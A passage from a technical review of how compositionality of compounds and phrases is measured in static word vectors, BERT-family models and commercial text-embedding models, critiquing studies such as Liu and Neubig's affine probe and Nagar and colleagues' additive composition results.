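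Miletić and colleagues think the German task may be harder because German forms compounds so freely that their parts take on more senses. The dataset also makes the task harder by including groups of compounds that share a word. Fifteen end in "Kette" (chain), among them "Bergkette" (mountain chain), "Hotelkette" (hotel chain) and "Halskette" (necklace, literally "neck chain"), so the scores have to reflect fairly fine differences in what "chain" means in each. Splitting the compounds may also have worsened BERT's results, since "Hals Kette" would rarely have appeared as two words in its training data. But the older vectors did much better on the same compounds, so the difficulty of the task can't be the whole explanation.

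In their historical study, Miletić and Schulte im Walde computed scores for English compounds in successive periods between 1830 and 2009 and used them to predict how compositional the compounds are today. They kept only the 60 most and 60 least compositional compounds and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and the compounds' frequency over time gave 0.631. The best BERT scores gave 0.849 and the best word2vec scores 0.844, a difference of less than one compound in 120. In predicting whether the modifier keeps its literal meaning, word2vec did much better than BERT, with 0.871 against 0.748.

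This is a good result for word2vec, because they trained it separately on each period of a corpus of about 430 million words, far less text than Cordeiro and colleagues used. It is less informative about history, because nearly all the useful information was already in the modern data. Adding the earlier periods to the most recent one raised accuracy by only 0.006 on average.

The study also found that the best layers depended on what was being compared. When the researchers compared words within a sentence, BERT's early layers again did best. When they compared the same word or compound in sentences from different periods, to measure how its meaning had changed, accuracy rose towards the later layers. Mixing in context makes the words of one sentence harder to tell apart, but it helps separate different uses of the same word. For example, "elbow room" means space to use a knife and fork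 in a text from 1907, and extra land for a park in one from 2007.

All the ratings in that study come from present-day speakers, so they can't show whether the scores for earlier periods were right. *Losing My Composure* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing scores for each decade with annotators' ratings for the same decade. For each compound, it fits a straight line to the scores and ratings and reports how closely the points follow it (R²). A high R² alone doesn't show that the score moved in the right direction, because a line can fit equally well when the score falls as the ratings rise.

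### Compounds written as one word

Buijtelaar and Pezzelle (2023), in *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds*, reached the opposite conclusion about layers. They studied 628 English compounds such as "handgun" and "muskrat", with human ratings of transparency and of dominance, which is how far the meaning depends on the right-hand word rather than the left. With L and R as the compound's cosines with its left and right words, their scores were

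transparency = 6 × (L + R) / 2 + 1

dominance = 5 × (R − L) + 5

The constants only stretch the scores to fit the raters' scales, so the transparency score ranks compounds exactly as ADD does.

For transparency, the large version of BERT reached 0.476, the base version 0.415 and GloVe 0.304. All three predicted dominance better, reaching 0.586, 0.563 and 0.541 respectively, possibly because subtracting L from R cancels anything that raises both cosines equally, such as anisotropy. The best layers were late ones, which for transparency were layer 20 of 24 in the large model and layer 9 of 12 in the base model.

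The different procedures probably explain much of the conflict over layers. Miletić and Schulte im Walde took all their vectors from the same sentence. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for "handgun", others for "hand" and others for "gun", and averaged the vectors for each word separately. Because the three words mostly came from different sentences, later layers were less likely to blend their vectors, and could help by identifying the sense of "hand" in each sentence. This fits the historical study, where later layers also did best in comparisons between sentences. But no one has yet run both procedures on the same compounds, and the difference in spelling may matter too.

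Context was essential for predicting transparency with BERT. When Buijtelaar and Pezzelle gave it each word without a surrounding sentence, the best transparency correlation was 0.316, about the same as GloVe's. Even without context, BERT was sensitive to the order of the parts. When they reversed the compounds, turning "wartime" into "timewar", the correlation for dominance fell from 0.39 to 0.11, so BERT was evidently doing more than giving each part a fixed weight.

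Compounds that the tokenizer split into more pieces got higher transparency scores, an unwanted effect of spelling. For instance, "snowboard" becomes "snow" and "##board", so its vector is built partly from the same starting entry as the vector for "snow". The tokenizer splits words mainly by how common strings of letters are, so its splits are poor evidence about meaning. The compounds that BERT scored as far too transparent included "muskrat" and "cheapskate", which people rate as opaque.

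Joshi (2025), in *The 'aftermath' of compounds*, repeated the comparison between base BERT and GloVe, obtained matching correlations with the human ratings, and concluded that BERT mirrors human judgements of transparency better. The paper's summary supports this with correlations of 0.23 and 0.10, but these relate BERT's transparency scores to the compounds' frequency and to separate human ratings of how predictable their meanings are, not to human ratings of transparency.

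| Correlation of transparency with | Human ratings | GloVe | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Predictability | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

People's transparency ratings are closely related to predictability and almost unrelated to frequency. BERT's scores depend less on frequency than GloVe's do, which counts in BERT's favour, but they are also less closely related to predictability. Joshi also reports that BERT's average scores are closer to the human averages. This is weak evidence because the averages depend on the constants used to convert cosines to the rating scale.

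### When a stored vector does better

The results divide according to the compounds under test.

| Compounds | Rating predicted | Best static result | Best BERT result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, two words | Whole compound | 0.726 (180 compounds) | 0.706 (280 compounds) |
| German | Modifier | 0.490 | 0.332 |
| German | Head | 0.590 | 0.433 |
| English, one word | Transparency | 0.304 | 0.476 |
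| English, one word | Dominance | 0.541 | 0.586 |

There are good reasons to expect a stored vector to measure compositionality well. The vector for "gravy_train" is learned only from occurrences of the compound, so it can end up far from the vectors for "gravy" and "train". In BERT, the compound's vector is an average of hidden states that still include the embeddings of its individual words, so some of the literal meaning is likely to survive even if BERT captures the idiom's meaning perfectly.

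Joining the compound into one token also keeps its uses from affecting the vectors of its individual words. Once "gravy train" is a single token, the vector for "gravy" comes only from sentences about gravy, and the score compares vectors learned from different text. In Miletić and Schulte im Walde's search, by contrast, every vector for "gravy" came from a sentence about a gravy train.

The one-word compounds are a problem for this explanation, because GloVe has a stored vector for "handgun" and still did worse than BERT. Weak static vectors may be part of the reason. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle used one ready-made set of GloVe vectors, while Cordeiro and colleagues built hundreds of models and found that GloVe reached only 0.638 on the English compounds where word2vec reached 0.726. BERT was also given separate sentences for each word, which removes one of its handicaps. A fairer test would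 add "gravy_train" to BERT's vocabulary, train it further on text containing the new token, and compare its vectors with word2vec vectors learned from the same text.

Stored vectors also require a list of compounds before training, and each compound must occur often enough for the model to learn its vector. Five of Cordeiro and colleagues' 180 English compounds were missing from a corpus of more than two billion words. A stored vector also merges all of a compound's uses. The vector for "brass ring" blends the prize with the piece of metal, and no composition function can separate them afterwards.

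## Predicting a phrase's vector from its parts

The scores described so far use a composition function chosen in advance, usually addition, with at most one tuned weight. Liu and Neubig instead learned the function from hundreds of thousands of ordinary phrases, then measured how well it predicted each phrase's vector. The predictions were mostly close, but their accuracy was only weakly related to people's judgments of how compositional the phrases were.

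### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed the measure that Liu and Neubig adapted. It starts from the formal principle of compositionality, which for a model f and a composition function * requires that

f(ab) = f(a) * f(b)

for every phrase ab. Vectors from a trained model almost never satisfy this exactly, so Andreas asks how closely a strictly compositional imitation of the model can match it. The imitation, f̂, has one adjustable vector η for each word and builds everything larger with the composition function:

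f̂(a) = η(a) for a single word

f̂(ab) = f̂(a) * f̂(b) for a phrase

In "health insurance policy", the first two words belong together, so the prediction is (η(health) * η(insurance)) * η(policy). The calculation follows the phrase's syntax tree, which gives the measure its name. An optimizer adjusts the word vectors to make the total distance between f and f̂ as small as possible across a dataset. The tree reconstruction error of one phrase x is the distance that remains:

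TRE(x) = δ(f(x), f̂(x))

where δ is any distance, such as 1 minus the cosine. The error is zero for every phrase exactly when the model meets the original condition.

Andreas proves that an unrestricted composition function can always bring the error to zero, just as a lookup table can, so the researcher has to restrict the function in advance. The adjustable word vectors carry a similar risk. If the composition function is addition and neither word of the toy idiom at (0.9, −0.5) occurs anywhere else in the data, the optimizer can put one word at (0.9, −0.5) and the other at (0, 0), and the idiom gets a perfect compositionality score. The error is informative only if each word's vector also has to fit other data, such as other phrases or the model's own vector for that word.

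Andreas tried the measure on the 90 compounds of Reddy and colleagues, using addition and static vectors trained on 250 million words of news text. The correlation with human ratings was −0.34. A negative correlation is expected, since a larger error should go with a lower rating. The extremes also look sensible, with "research project" among the smallest errors and "lip service" and "nest egg" among the largest. But simpler comparisons of static vectors had reached correlations of 0.714 and 0.812 on the same compounds. The smaller corpus may explain part of the gap, and so may the adjustable word vectors, which can shift to fit an idiom.

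Liu and Neubig turned the procedure around. They took the vectors of the parts from the language model itself and adjusted the function:

f̂ = the f in F that minimizes the average of d(r(x), f(r(a), r(b)))

Here r(x) is the model's vector for the phrase, r(a) and r(b) are its vectors for the two parts, d is cosine distance, and F is the family of allowed functions. The parts can themselves be phrases. A phrase's compositionality score is the cosine between r(x) and the prediction.

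### The probes and the choice of the affine one

Liu and Neubig learned the function from phrases in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with a syntax tree for every sentence. They extracted 823,000 different phrases of two or more words, most often three, and converted the trees so that every phrase split into two parts. They fed the phrases and their parts separately into the base versions of BERT, its later relatives RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and GPT-2. From the last layer, they took either the average of all the token vectors or the vector of a single token, which was the special start token in the BERT family and the last token in GPT-2.

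They compared six probes, after discarding coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication as extremely inaccurate.

| Probe | Prediction for the phrase | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Copy left | r(a) | Nothing |
| Copy right | r(b) | Nothing |
| Additive | r(a) + r(b) | Nothing |
| Linear | α₁r(a) + α₂r(b) | Two weights |
| Affine | α₁r(a) + α₂r(b) + β | Two weights and a constant |
| Neural network | Three layers applied to r(a) and r(b) | The layers' weights |

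In BERT, using the start token, the affine probe's prediction for "green eggs and ham" is

r(green eggs and ham) ≈ 12 r(green eggs) + 20 r(and ham) + β

The weights 12 and 20 are the same for every phrase. Cosine ignores length, so without the constant β, only the ratio of the weights would matter, and weights of 3 and 5 would give the same result. With β included, larger weights reduce its effect.

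The right part had the larger weight in the other models too, though the ratio varied. The way the phrases are split probably explains much of the right part's larger weight. The most common type, with 77,716 phrases, is a preposition followed by a noun phrase, as in "in" + "American romance", where the right part contains nearly all of the text.

Liu and Neubig trained each probe on 90% of the phrases and tested it on phrases it had not seen. They also trained each probe on samples as small as 0.005% of the data, to favour probes that learn quickly. The affine probe had the highest cosine for all seven kinds of vector with published scores and did best in most of the learning-speed comparisons, so they used it for the rest of the study.

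The raw cosines are hard to interpret because of anisotropy. For RoBERTa's start token the affine probe reached 0.9995, but copying the left part reached 0.9985. To correct for this, Liu and Neubig also measured how far each prediction lay from the vector of a random phrase, and divided:

error ratio = distance to the right phrase / distance to a random phrase

A ratio near 0 means the prediction is specific to its phrase, and a ratio near 1 means it fits a random phrase equally well.

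| Vectors | Copy left | Copy right | Additive | Affine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, start token | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa, start token | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| DeBERTa, start token | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| BERT, average | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DeBERTa, average | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
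| GPT-2, average | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The table omits GPT-2's last token because its published figures are identical to those for BERT's start token, presumably through a copying error. Liu and Neubig say that the affine probe still does best in most cases after the correction, but it has the lowest ratio in only three of these seven rows. Copying the right part's vector, which involves no composition, does about as well for several kinds of vector. Much of the predictability of a phrase's vector comes from its resemblance to the vector of its right part.

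Results on DeBERTa's start token show how the affine probe's constant term can mislead. On this token, the affine probe has the best raw cosine of any probe, 0.9997, but the worst error ratio. That ratio implies that its predictions also have a cosine of about 0.9997 with the vectors of random phrases. The probe seems to have learned to predict roughly the average phrase vector, which is close to every phrase's vector because they all lie in a narrow cone. Its score here mostly measures how typical a phrase's vector is.

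The neural network didn't outperform the other probes, but this doesn't prove that composition in these models is simple. The published sizes of its weight matrices are compatible only if it processes each coordinate separately, predicting the phrase's tenth coordinate, for example, from the tenth coordinates of the parts. The linear and affine probes have the same limitation. Older composition models often used a full matrix in place of each weight, which lets every coordinate of a word influence every coordinate of the phrase.

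### Phrase type, names and length

With averaged vectors, phrases made of two proper nouns scored low, as one might expect, since what a name like "Honolulu Harbor" refers to is partly a matter of convention. With start-token vectors, the low-scoring phrases included some, such as "the way", that few people would call idiomatic.

Names and numerical expressions, identified by an automatic tagger, scored lower than other phrases for every kind of vector except RoBERTa's start token. With RoBERTa's averaged vectors, amounts containing "million" or "billion" scored high, while amounts beginning with "about" or "more than" scored low. Meaning is unlikely to explain that difference, since "more than" changes the meaning of an amount in a regular way.

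Among the two-noun names, "Dr. Volgelstein" and "M. Bluthenzweig" scored high with RoBERTa's start-token vectors, while "Alexander Hamilton" and "Edward Thompson" scored low. This may be because RoBERTa learned something specific about "Alexander Hamilton" that neither name carries alone, or because "Dr." adds so little that the phrase's vector stays close to the surname's.

Length had a much larger effect than either. For averaged vectors, the correlation between a phrase's length in words and its score was 0.71 in BERT and RoBERTa and 0.79 in DeBERTa. For start-token vectors it ranged only from −0.07 to 0.17. Liu and Neubig conclude that longer phrases are better approximated by an affine function of their parts, but simple arithmetic may account for much of this. If hidden states didn't depend on context, and leaving special tokens aside, the average for a phrase with m tokens in its left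 part and n in its right would be exactly

r(ab) = (m r(a) + n r(b)) / (m + n)

whatever the phrase meant. When a long phrase consists of one short word and a long remainder, its average is almost the same as the remainder's. Context does change the hidden states, but in GPT-2 only those of the right part.

### Comparing the scores with human ratings

In the older sets of English compounds, people's ratings depend on phrase frequency. To avoid this in their comparison with human ratings, Liu and Neubig built CHIP, a set of 1,001 idioms and matched phrases. For each idiom, they looked for three phrases with the same grammatical structure and the closest available frequency. For example, they matched "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners", and "school of hard knocks" with "field of social studies".

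Three graduate students rated every phrase as not compositional (1), somewhat compositional (2) or fully compositional (3), and rated how much each part contributed to the meaning. They could leave a phrase blank if it made no sense on its own, and the analysis ignored those blanks, according to *lm compositionality*, the study's code repository. The matching worked, since the correlation between frequency and the average ratings was only 0.008.

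| Vectors | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with length | Subphrase test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, start token | −0.02 | 0.22 | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa, start token | 0.19 | 0.02 | 45.9% |
| DeBERTa, start token | 0.01 | 0.41 | 45.6% |
| GPT-2, last token | 0.01 | 0.32 | 43.9% |
| BERT, average | 0.13 | 0.01 | 52.9% |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.14 | 0.37 | 45.0% |
| DeBERTa, average | −0.04 | 0.45 | 46.2% |
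| GPT-2, average | −0.05 | 0.31 | 45.3% |

The best of the eight correlations with the ratings was 0.19, and five were close to zero. The correlation for GPT-2's last token, 0.009 before rounding, doesn't fit its published significance level (p = 0.027). A correlation of 0.094 would fit, so the published figure may have an extra zero, but even 0.094 would be weak.

Neither noise in the ratings nor the many ties that a three-point scale produces can explain such low correlations. Agreement among the three raters was 0.66 (Krippendorff's α), which by the earlier formula puts the noise ceiling at about 0.92. As for ties, if a quarter of the phrases were idioms and the raters had only separated them from the rest, a score that made the same separation would still reach a correlation of 0.75.

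For most of the vectors, length predicts the score better than human ratings do. The ratings themselves had almost no relationship with length (0.06). A more controlled test compares each idiom with a matched phrase that has the same grammatical structure. Liu and Neubig kept the pairs in which people rated the idiom as less compositional and counted how often the idiom also had the lower score. Accuracy ranged from 46% to 60%, with the highest from RoBERTa's start token. Guessing would give 50%. Matching removes much of the influence of length and construction, so those can't be the only reasons for the weak results.

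### The subphrase test

The last column of the table comes from a test that doesn't use the affine probe. Where people thought that one part, a, contributed more to the meaning than the other part, b, Liu and Neubig checked how often

d(r(x), r(a)) > d(r(x), r(b))

They report that most models did worse than chance. But d is cosine distance elsewhere in the study. If it is also a distance here, the inequality holds when the phrase is farther from the more important part, so a percentage below 50 is better than chance. GPT-2's 43.9% would then be a mild success, with the phrase closer to the more important part 56.1% of the time.

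One of their examples suggests that they meant similarity. They list "noble gas" as an error because people thought "gas" contributed more, while RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was more similar to its vector for "noble". That is an error only if the word with the more similar vector is supposed to be the one that contributes more. The example isn't conclusive, though, because they would have described it the same way if their program calculated distances and they read the larger number as greater similarity.

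The conclusion is weak under either reading. All eight percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 342, which suggests that the test used 342 phrases. With 342 phrases, guessing would score between about 45% and 55% nineteen times out of twenty. Only GPT-2's last-token result falls outside that range, and one such result out of eight isn't surprising. The test therefore gives little reason to think that the models favour either the wrong part or the right one.

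### Why a predictable vector need not mean a compositional meaning

Liu and Neubig infer from the weak correlations that language models may not accurately distinguish compositional phrases from idioms. This inference holds only if the probe's error reflects how the model represents meaning, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

A vector can be predictable because it records very little. If a model gave every phrase the same vector, the affine probe would predict all of them perfectly. Andreas saw this happen when training 100 pairs of small networks to communicate. In each pair, a "speaker" described two objects with a string of characters, and a "listener" had to reconstruct the objects from it. The languages with the lowest tree reconstruction error tended to be less successful (r = 0.57 between error and reward), largely because some speakers used a trivially compositional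 but useless language, sending the same message whatever the objects were.

A phrase can also score low because its grammatical construction is unusual, even if it isn't an idiom. In the formal principle, each construction has its own composition function, but the affine probe uses a single pair of weights for all of them. The treebank phrases contain 50,260 types of construction, many of which occur only once.

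Feeding the models phrases without a sentence also put them at a disadvantage. The raters had instructions to use the idiomatic meaning whenever a phrase also had a literal one, and to look up phrases they didn't know, but the models had no such instructions. If BERT represented "black box" on its own as a box that is black, that reading would be reasonable, but the resulting high score would count as a mistake in CHIP.

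The choice of layer may also matter. Liu and Neubig used only the last of twelve layers, whereas the first layer did best in the search by Miletić and Schulte im Walde. That search used words in sentences, so its result may not apply here, but it gives some reason to doubt that the last layer is a good choice.

The four models date from 2018 to 2021 and are small by current standards, so the results are not direct evidence about current models. They show that one simple probe of the four models' last layers measures compositionality poorly. They are much weaker evidence about whether these models can tell idioms from literal phrases.

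### What later work has changed

Later studies also predict a whole from its parts, but change the models, the function or the phrases. Nagar and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, to predict the vectors of one-word compounds in embedding models. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) examines models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and compares their internal vectors with their performance on tasks.

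Encoding the parts separately, as Liu and Neubig did, may suit some model families better than others. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on words that a tokenizer had split in two, which checked whether a linear transformation could match the sum of the pieces' vectors to the vector of the whole word. This worked in Aya and Gemma 2 when the model processed the pieces separately, but in Llama only when it processed them together. Processing the pieces together gave a closer match in all the models. But the hidden states then already contain information about neighbouring pieces, so a close match is weaker evidence that the parts alone determine the whole.

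An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, used a similar error to predict behaviour. They trained small transformers on artificial commands such as "jump twice", whose correct output is "jump jump", and inserted varying numbers of meaningless words. They also trained probes to predict a command's vector from the vectors of its parts. Across the experiments with inserted words, the probes' error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Penalising this error during training lowered it and raised accuracy (p = 0.023).

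If this holds up, it would show that predictability matters for what a model can do, but the published definition has a flaw. The target for "jump twice" is the average of the two hidden states that the probe receives as inputs, so a probe that adds half of each will predict the target exactly for any model. Any remaining error must come from imperfect probe training or from the size and spread of the vectors. That error could still be related to accuracy, but it wouldn't measure compositionality.

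The choice of function disappears altogether in the measure from Wold, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Idiomaticity in Text Embedding Models with 𝜺-compositionality*. It is based on substitutivity, which they show to be equivalent, under a single grammar rule, to the condition Andreas starts from. Since perfect synonyms hardly exist, they relax the principle to a ratio of distances:

ε = d(r(ac), r(bc)) / d(r(a), r(b)) − 1

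Here a and b are near-synonyms, such as "dark" and "black", and c is the rest of the sentence, including the other half of "black box". Sharing a context should normally bring the two vectors closer and make ε negative. Wold and colleagues calculated ε for 275 compounds in 825 sentences and compared idiomatic compounds with compositional ones instead of interpreting ε by itself. Most of the embedding models they tested distinguished the two groups, to varying degrees. This result is more encouraging than Liu and Neubig's, but it comes from different models, phrases in full sentences and a different kind of measure, so it can't show which of these changes explains the improvement.

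### Squeezing a tree network

The affine probe is one way to build a deliberately simple imitation of a model. Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, build one by restricting the capacity of the model itself. Their networks are Tree-LSTMs, which work up a sentence's syntax tree and calculate each phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts. This design doesn't guarantee compositional processing, because a network with enough capacity can pass the identities of individual words up the tree and interpret them only at the level of the whole sentence. A bottleneck limits how much information each phrase can pass up, so the network has to encode a meaning for the phrase early.

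They tried three bottlenecks. One gave the network fewer hidden units, and another, called dropout, set a random share of them to zero during training. The third added a penalty for keeping information, so that training minimized

β × I(X, Z) − I(Z, Y)

where I(X, Z) is the information that the compressed vector Z keeps about the original vector X, and I(Z, Y) is the information it has about the right answer Y. A larger β squeezes harder.

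The score of a phrase or sentence is the distance between its vectors in the ordinary network and in the squeezed one. Networks trained separately use unrelated coordinates, so Dankers and Titov either trained the squeezed network to match the ordinary one or aligned the two networks' vectors afterwards with linear transformations. Vectors should change little for examples whose meaning builds up locally, and more for those that need words from elsewhere in the sentence.

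They first tested this on arithmetic, where they could plant the exceptions. The expressions used addition, subtraction, brackets and whole numbers from −10 to 10. In 12% of the training data, a 0 in the right half of the expression took the value of the leftmost number. In (5 + 1) − (0 + 2), for example, the 0 counts as 5, so the answer is −1 instead of 4. A network can't work out the right-hand bracket without the left-hand one, because the value of the 0 depends on it.

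The ordinary networks came close to the correct answers even for the exceptions. Adding a bottleneck hurt performance on the exceptions far more than on the regular expressions, and ranking the expressions by distance put the exceptions towards the end. This worked with all three types of bottleneck, as long as the bottleneck was strong enough. Natural phrases can't provide this useful check, because here the researchers knew exactly which examples broke the rule.

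For natural language, they used sentences from film reviews, labelled from very negative to very positive. Sentences whose overall sentiment was similar to that of their parts came early in the ranking, while those containing idioms, sarcasm or mixed feelings tended to come late. They also gave a network each word's sentiment but not the word itself. Squeezed networks made predictions more like this network's, unless the squeeze was so strong that they stopped working.

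The sentences ranked least compositional were also harder for other networks. An ordinary LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, was 39% accurate when the test set consisted of the least compositional sentences and 51% accurate when it consisted of the most compositional ones. For RoBERTa, the figures were 52% and 55%. But sentences can be hard for many reasons besides low compositionality.

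"Compositional" has a narrow sense here, because the network learns only as much about meaning as predicting sentiment requires. One version of the ranking put "lacks heart, depth and, most of all, purpose" near the non-compositional end, although people could easily work out its meaning from its parts. Only the conventional use of "heart" is idiomatic, and "lacks" reverses the favourable words after it, as it would in any sentence. The different versions of the score also produced quite different rankings, and without human ratings of these sentences there is no direct way to decide which is best.

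Unlike the affine probe, the bottleneck score doesn't require guessing the form of the composition function, and it applies to whole sentences as easily as to pairs of words. But it requires training new networks for a particular task, on sentences whose syntax trees are already known, so it scores the examples in a dataset rather than the vectors of an existing language model. Dankers and Titov suggest extending it by pairing a transformer with a version that works up the syntax tree, provided that version isn't too powerful. This condition matters because, in their arithmetic experiment, a Tree-LSTM without a bottleneck learned the planted exceptions, which would have made them look as compositional as the other examples.

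## Additive composition in text-embedding models

Liu and Neubig studied models trained to predict words, so they had to build phrase vectors from hidden states. Text-embedding models instead turn any text into a single vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Search systems use them to match questions with documents. Nagar and colleagues tested three commercial ones, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, alongside BERT. In the commercial models, the sum of two words' vectors approximates the vector of their compound fairly well. But the fit depends only weakly on how predictable people find the compound's meaning, so it is a poor guide to whether a compound is idiomatic.

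### Six composition functions

Nagar and colleagues took one-word compounds such as "bookstore" and "dumbbell" from LADEC and gave each model the compound and its two words separately, without a sentence. For BERT, they used the start token's vector from the last layer. They then tried six ways of predicting the compound's vector from the vectors of its first word (u) and its second (v):

- **Simple addition:** u + v
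- **Weighted addition:** αu + βv, with two learned weights
- **Multiplication:** each coordinate of u times the matching coordinate of v
- **Dilation:** (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u, with one learned number, λ
- **Ridge regression:** Au + Bv, usually plus a constant vector, where A and B are matrices of learned weights
- **Neural network:** two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units

Dilation stretches the part of v that points along u by a factor of λ. If both vectors have length 1, the result is v + (λ − 1)cos(u, v)u, a weighted sum in which the weight of u depends on how similar the two words are. For Google's model, the learned λ was 3.11, which weights the two words equally when their cosine is 0.47, so it is unsurprising that dilation and addition gave almost the same results.

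The table gives the average cosine between the predicted vector and the compound's actual vector.

| Function | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Weighted addition | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Multiplication | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |
| Dilation | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.932 |
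| Neural network | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.932 |

Multiplication fails because it loses the coordinates' signs. Two negative coordinates give a positive product, as two positive ones do. BERT's −0.610 probably arises because a few large coordinates dominate its cosines. If one of those coordinates is negative in every vector, multiplication makes it positive in every prediction.

Ridge regression has the highest cosine in all four models, though the neural network ties with it on BERT. OpenAI's vectors have 3,072 coordinates, so A and B together contain about 19 million weights, fitted to fewer than 9,000 compounds. Ridge regression's advantage is hard to judge because Nagar and colleagues mention a held-out test set only for the neural network. If they scored ridge regression on the compounds they had fitted it to, its cosines are too high.

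Simple addition has no parameters to fit, so its results are easier to interpret. The square of a cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the prediction. That share is about 73% for Google's model and only about 37% for OpenAI's. The remainder could hold a lot of meaning that the two words don't supply. Addition also ignores order, so it predicts the same vector for "boathouse" as for "houseboat". Two such compounds could each have a cosine of 0.85 with that prediction but only 0.45 with each other.

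### Why BERT's 0.89 is worse than OpenAI's 0.61

Going by the raw cosines for addition, BERT is the most compositional of the four models and OpenAI's the least. To see how much of this comes from anisotropy, Nagar and colleagues computed cosines for 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as "hamstring" and "turtleneck". They then measured how far the distribution of these random cosines differed from the distribution of cosines between predictions and compounds, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

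JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M)

The sum is over the possible values, which here are ranges of cosine. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If P and Q are each split evenly between two ranges and have exactly one range in common, the divergence is 0.5.

| Function | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
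|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.819 | 0.289 |
| Ridge regression | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.501 |

BERT's predictions have higher cosines with the right compounds than OpenAI's do, but random pairs of compounds also have high cosines in BERT. Almost all of OpenAI's cosines are higher than those of random pairs, so OpenAI ranks above BERT when random pairs are used as the baseline.

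The values for the three commercial models may be similar only because they are near the measure's maximum. The Jensen-Shannon function in SciPy, a widely used software library, returns the square root of the divergence and uses natural logarithms by default, so its maximum is √(ln 2), or 0.833. Nagar and colleagues don't name their software, but their highest published value is 0.832, so they probably used this function or an equivalent one. If so, addition reaches 97% to 99% of the maximum divergence in the commercial models, and 12% in BERT. Values this close to the maximum can't show which of the three commercial models is the most additive, or whether ridge regression really improves on addition.

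Random pairs of compounds are also too easy a comparison. Suppose every two unrelated vectors in a model have a cosine of t. The sum of two words will then have a cosine of

2t / √(2 + 2t)

with a compound unrelated to either of them. This is higher than t, because each word's peculiarities count for less in the sum. If t is 0.85, the sum scores 0.88. A function that ignored the words and always predicted the average compound would score √t, or 0.92. BERT's published scores are 0.89 for addition and 0.93 for ridge regression. The value of 0.85 is only an illustration, but it shows that a model as crowded as this could produce similar scores without any composition.

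This bonus never exceeds 0.08 for addition, so it is unlikely to explain the near-complete separation in the commercial models. It can reach 0.25 for a function that can learn a constant. Liu and Neubig's error ratio avoids the problem by comparing each prediction with both the right phrase and a random one.

### Invented compounds

A model might place "bookstore" near "book" and "store" because it has seen all three words in similar texts. To test whether addition also works for compounds a model has never seen, Nagar and colleagues paired first and second words from LADEC at random, removed any existing words, and kept 10,000 of the results, including "zoodough", "widowrise" and "hemnut".

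In Mistral's model, simple addition predicted the invented compounds slightly better than the real ones, with an average cosine of 0.862 against 0.854. Ridge regression did too, at 0.925 against 0.914. The published weights for weighted addition show that Nagar and colleagues fitted it separately to the invented compounds. If they did the same for ridge regression, its result doesn't show that a function learned from real compounds also works on invented ones. This doesn't affect simple addition, which has no weights to fit.

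Nagar and colleagues conclude that compositionality comes from the architecture of the models rather than from their training. The experiment can't establish this, because it shows only that addition can work for a compound that wasn't in the training data. Mistral's model was still trained on "zoo", "dough" and many real compounds, and it could have learned from them a general way of combining words. People can also make sense of "zoodough" because they have learned English.

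Separating the effects of architecture from those of training requires comparing models that share an architecture but differ in their training, preferably including one with no training at all. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) uses a version of this approach. Its transformers kept their random internal weights, and only the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens were trained. They still succeeded at all four tasks, including modular addition, and outperformed fully trained LSTMs. This is good evidence that the transformer architecture helps with those tasks, because the internal layers were not trained on them. Nagar and colleagues made no such comparison and acknowledge that they didn't analyse the role of training data.

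An invented compound such as "zoodough" has no established meaning, so a model has little to work with except its parts, and the compound's vector should be close to their sum. Real compounds do have established meanings, and some of these, such as that of "hotdog", differ greatly from the literal ones. Yet the average cosine was only 0.008 lower for real compounds than for invented ones. This may be because most compounds in LADEC are fairly literal, or because the established meanings of opaque compounds barely affect their vectors. The averages are consistent with both explanations. Comparing each opaque compound with invented compounds that share one of its words could help distinguish them, by showing whether the opaque compound is harder to predict.

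### Comparing the cosines with human ratings

Nagar and colleagues also correlated each compound's cosine with the human ratings in LADEC. These are ordinary (Pearson) correlations rather than rank correlations.

| Human rating | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the compound's meaning | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| Transparency (629 compounds) | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
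| Meaning retained from first word | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| Meaning retained from second word | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 |

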